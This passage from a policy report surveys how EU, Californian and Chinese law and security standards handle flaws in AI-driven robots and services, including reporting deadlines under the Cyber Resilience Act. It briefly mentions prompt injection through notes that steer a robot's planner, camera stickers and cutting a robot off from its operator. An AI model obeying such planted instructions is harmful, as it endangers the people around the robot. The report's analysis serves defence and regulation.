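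That is a good argument about where to attach the number, but following it leaves large gaps. OpenAI's policy excludes jailbreaks and other model behaviour, and the company generally assigns no number to flaws on its own servers. Microsoft did assign one to EchoLeak, which it fixed entirely on its servers. Two companies could therefore have the same flaw and only one would appear in the catalogue. CIRCL's page on the prompt injection class lists just 29 records, the latest from November 2026. That count reflects what companies record more than how often the attack works.

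AI tools are also straining the catalogue by finding so many flaws. At a forum in July, the CVE Program (2026) heard that this has increased the work at every stage of checking, repairing and numbering them. Participants stressed that more flaws do not automatically mean more risk.

### Reporting duties in the European Union

Disclosure policies are voluntary, but the EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) now makes some reports compulsory. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers of connected hardware and software have had to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, they must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem and a full notification within 72 hours. They must then send a final report, within 14 days of a fix becoming available for a vulnerability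 or within a month for an incident.

The *Frequently Asked Questions* from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, confirm that the duty covers products sold before the law's other requirements take effect. Under their definition, a flaw is actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor used it without the system owner's permission. Laflamme's tests on Unitree robots would not meet that definition. If a thief used the same flaws to watch someone's kitchen and Unitree learned of it, the 24-hour reporting deadline would start. A manufacturer that keeps few logs may never learn of such an attack, so careful companies are more likely to have to report than careless ones.

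The reporting form asks for a CVE number only if one is available, so the lack of one should not excuse a manufacturer from reporting an attack on a model. ENISA must also publish a trend report every two years, the first by September 2028. These reports could provide some of the incident data missing from the robot flaw database, but they will leave out attacks that no manufacturer noticed.

The rest of the CRA applies from 11 December 2027. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Commission's July guidance, describes several duties that matter for learned systems:

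- **Support.** The manufacturer must handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, unless people are expected to use the product for less time.
- **Testing.** Regular tests must continue throughout that period. Repeating the same tests unchanged does not suffice, because the manufacturer has to review whether new threats call for new ones.
- **Updates.** An update that significantly alters the product's security risk can make it legally a new product, which needs a fresh assessment. Replacing the home robot's planner might qualify.
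- **Risks without a fix.** If available measures cannot deal with a risk adequately, the manufacturer may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose.

The last duty could have the largest effect on prompt injection. A manufacturer that cannot stop its planner from following instructions in strangers' notes may have to remove the skills that make following them dangerous. But the guidance is not legally binding, and no court has ruled on that interpretation.

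The CRA covers products, including any remote processing that the manufacturer designed and the product needs to perform a function. The home robot's cloud planner appears to meet that description, but a planner rented from a general-purpose AI company might not. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), an association of technology companies, argued that general-purpose cloud services should stay outside the CRA because another EU law, NIS2, already covers their security.

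The CRA generally does not cover AI services that people use only through a browser. It does cover apps that users install on their phones, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. The servers behind such an app may count as its remote processing, so the same chatbot could be covered for customers who install it but not for those who use it in a browser. If a browser-only service leaks personal data, EU data protection law can still require a report within 72 hours.

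### The AI Act and the Machinery Regulation

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, it calls for measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. The article is unusually specific about learned behaviour, but it does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

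| Law | Home robot | Browser-only AI service | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRA, reporting | Yes, including robots already sold | Generally no | 11 September 2026 |
| CRA, product requirements | Yes | Generally no | 11 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Possibly, depending on how the law classes the robot | Only for listed high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants | 2 August 2028 for products, 2 December 2027 for listed uses |
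| Machinery Regulation | Only if the robot is not an exempt household appliance | No | 20 January 2027, with AI requirements to follow by 2 August 2028 |

Whether Article 15 applies directly to a home robot depends partly on how the robot is classified. The European Union's Machinery Regulation exempts household appliances covered by EU rules for low-voltage or radio equipment, and a domestic robot with Wi-Fi may be one. If so, Article 15 could apply directly, provided that the robot's AI is a safety component and the product rules require an outside body to assess it. If the robot counts as machinery instead, Article 15 does not apply directly, because the Omnibus moved machinery to a separate regime. The Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation by August 2028. EUROGIP, a French body concerned with workplace risks, notes in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*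 that the effect will depend on what those requirements contain.

Whether a VLA is a safety component is also debatable. Under the Omnibus, software meant only for convenience or automation does not fulfil a safety function, and this seems to cover a VLA used to lay the table. But the definition also includes any component whose failure endangers people, which fits a VLA that could fail by swinging a glass at somebody's head.

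A transitional rule could discourage manufacturers from fixing flaws. A high-risk system already on the market before the deadline is exempt from the new requirements as long as its design does not change significantly, and the manufacturer may keep selling new units of the same model. If retraining the VLA to resist patches counted as a significant change, the safer version would have to meet Article 15, while the older one would remain exempt.

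The existing text of the Machinery Regulation contains security requirements. Control systems must withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties", and nothing may prevent a machine from stopping once it has received the command. A failed wireless connection must not create a hazard. The Vision 60 would have trouble meeting these rules if they applied to it, because an attacker could cut off its operator. A machine with self-evolving behaviour must also stay within its defined task and movement space. A narrow skill interface and a distance limit enforce something close to this.

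The same regulation requires the machine to keep records of interventions and of safety software versions for five years after each upload, and data on safety-related decisions for one year. These records are kept only to demonstrate compliance when an authority makes a reasoned request, so a manufacturer could hardly use the requirement to justify keeping a guest's picture as training data.

### Rules in California and China

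A California law in force since 2020 requires makers of connected devices to include "reasonable" security features. If a device accepts logins from outside the local network, a preset password must be unique to each unit, or the user must set a new one before first use. The law concerns physical devices, so it would cover the home robot but not a cloud-only service. Unitree's shared Bluetooth keys look hard to defend as reasonable, though the password rule may not apply to them. The law does not require anyone to report a flaw.

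China's 2021 rules on vulnerabilities in network products require a provider to tell the industry ministry about a flaw within two days of learning of it, whether or not anyone has exploited it. The rules also restrict publication before a fix is ready and forbid passing undisclosed details to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's provider. If the rules apply to Unitree's robots, a researcher abroad who privately reports a flaw to the company should expect the Chinese government to know within days.

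Early reporting can help an authority warn other users, but it also gives the authority a list of flaws that attackers could still exploit. The EU's narrower reporting duty carries less of this risk because it covers flaws that attackers are already using. The EU also lets national response teams delay passing on a report in exceptional circumstances.

### Voluntary standards

Standards describe good practice in far more detail than these laws do. They are usually voluntary unless a contract or regulator requires them, but following them can still have legal effect. Under the Omnibus, a manufacturer of high-risk machinery that follows the officially recognised AI standards will be presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements.

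ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots and the work cells around them. The revision added cybersecurity requirements for cases where an attack could affect safety, so a factory has to consider whether an intruder could change a speed limit or disable a stop function. The standard was not written for household robots.

IEC 62443 is a series of standards for industrial control systems. It calls for a plant to divide its network into zones, control the connections between them, and choose one of four security levels based on how capable it expects an attacker to be. Following it would have kept an infected office computer away from the Universal Robots arms, but zones don't prevent attacks that use a sticker in front of a camera.

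ETSI EN 304 223 is a European standard for securing AI models and systems from design to retirement. Developers who follow it document their data and models, assess threats such as poisoning and prompt injection, and keep monitoring after release. NIST's control overlays, a project begun in 2025, select and adapt security controls from the agency's large catalogue for particular uses of AI, including agents. They should be easiest to adopt for organisations that already use the catalogue.

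ISO's revision, the ETSI standard and the NIST overlays are too recent to have much of a record of preventing incidents. IEC 62443 is older, but its effect is hard to isolate because a plant that pays for certification probably also has more security staff and newer equipment. A fair comparison would need plants that were similar before some adopted the standard and that were equally likely to notice an intrusion. Otherwise, a plant that follows the standard can look worse because its better monitoring detects attacks that other plants miss.
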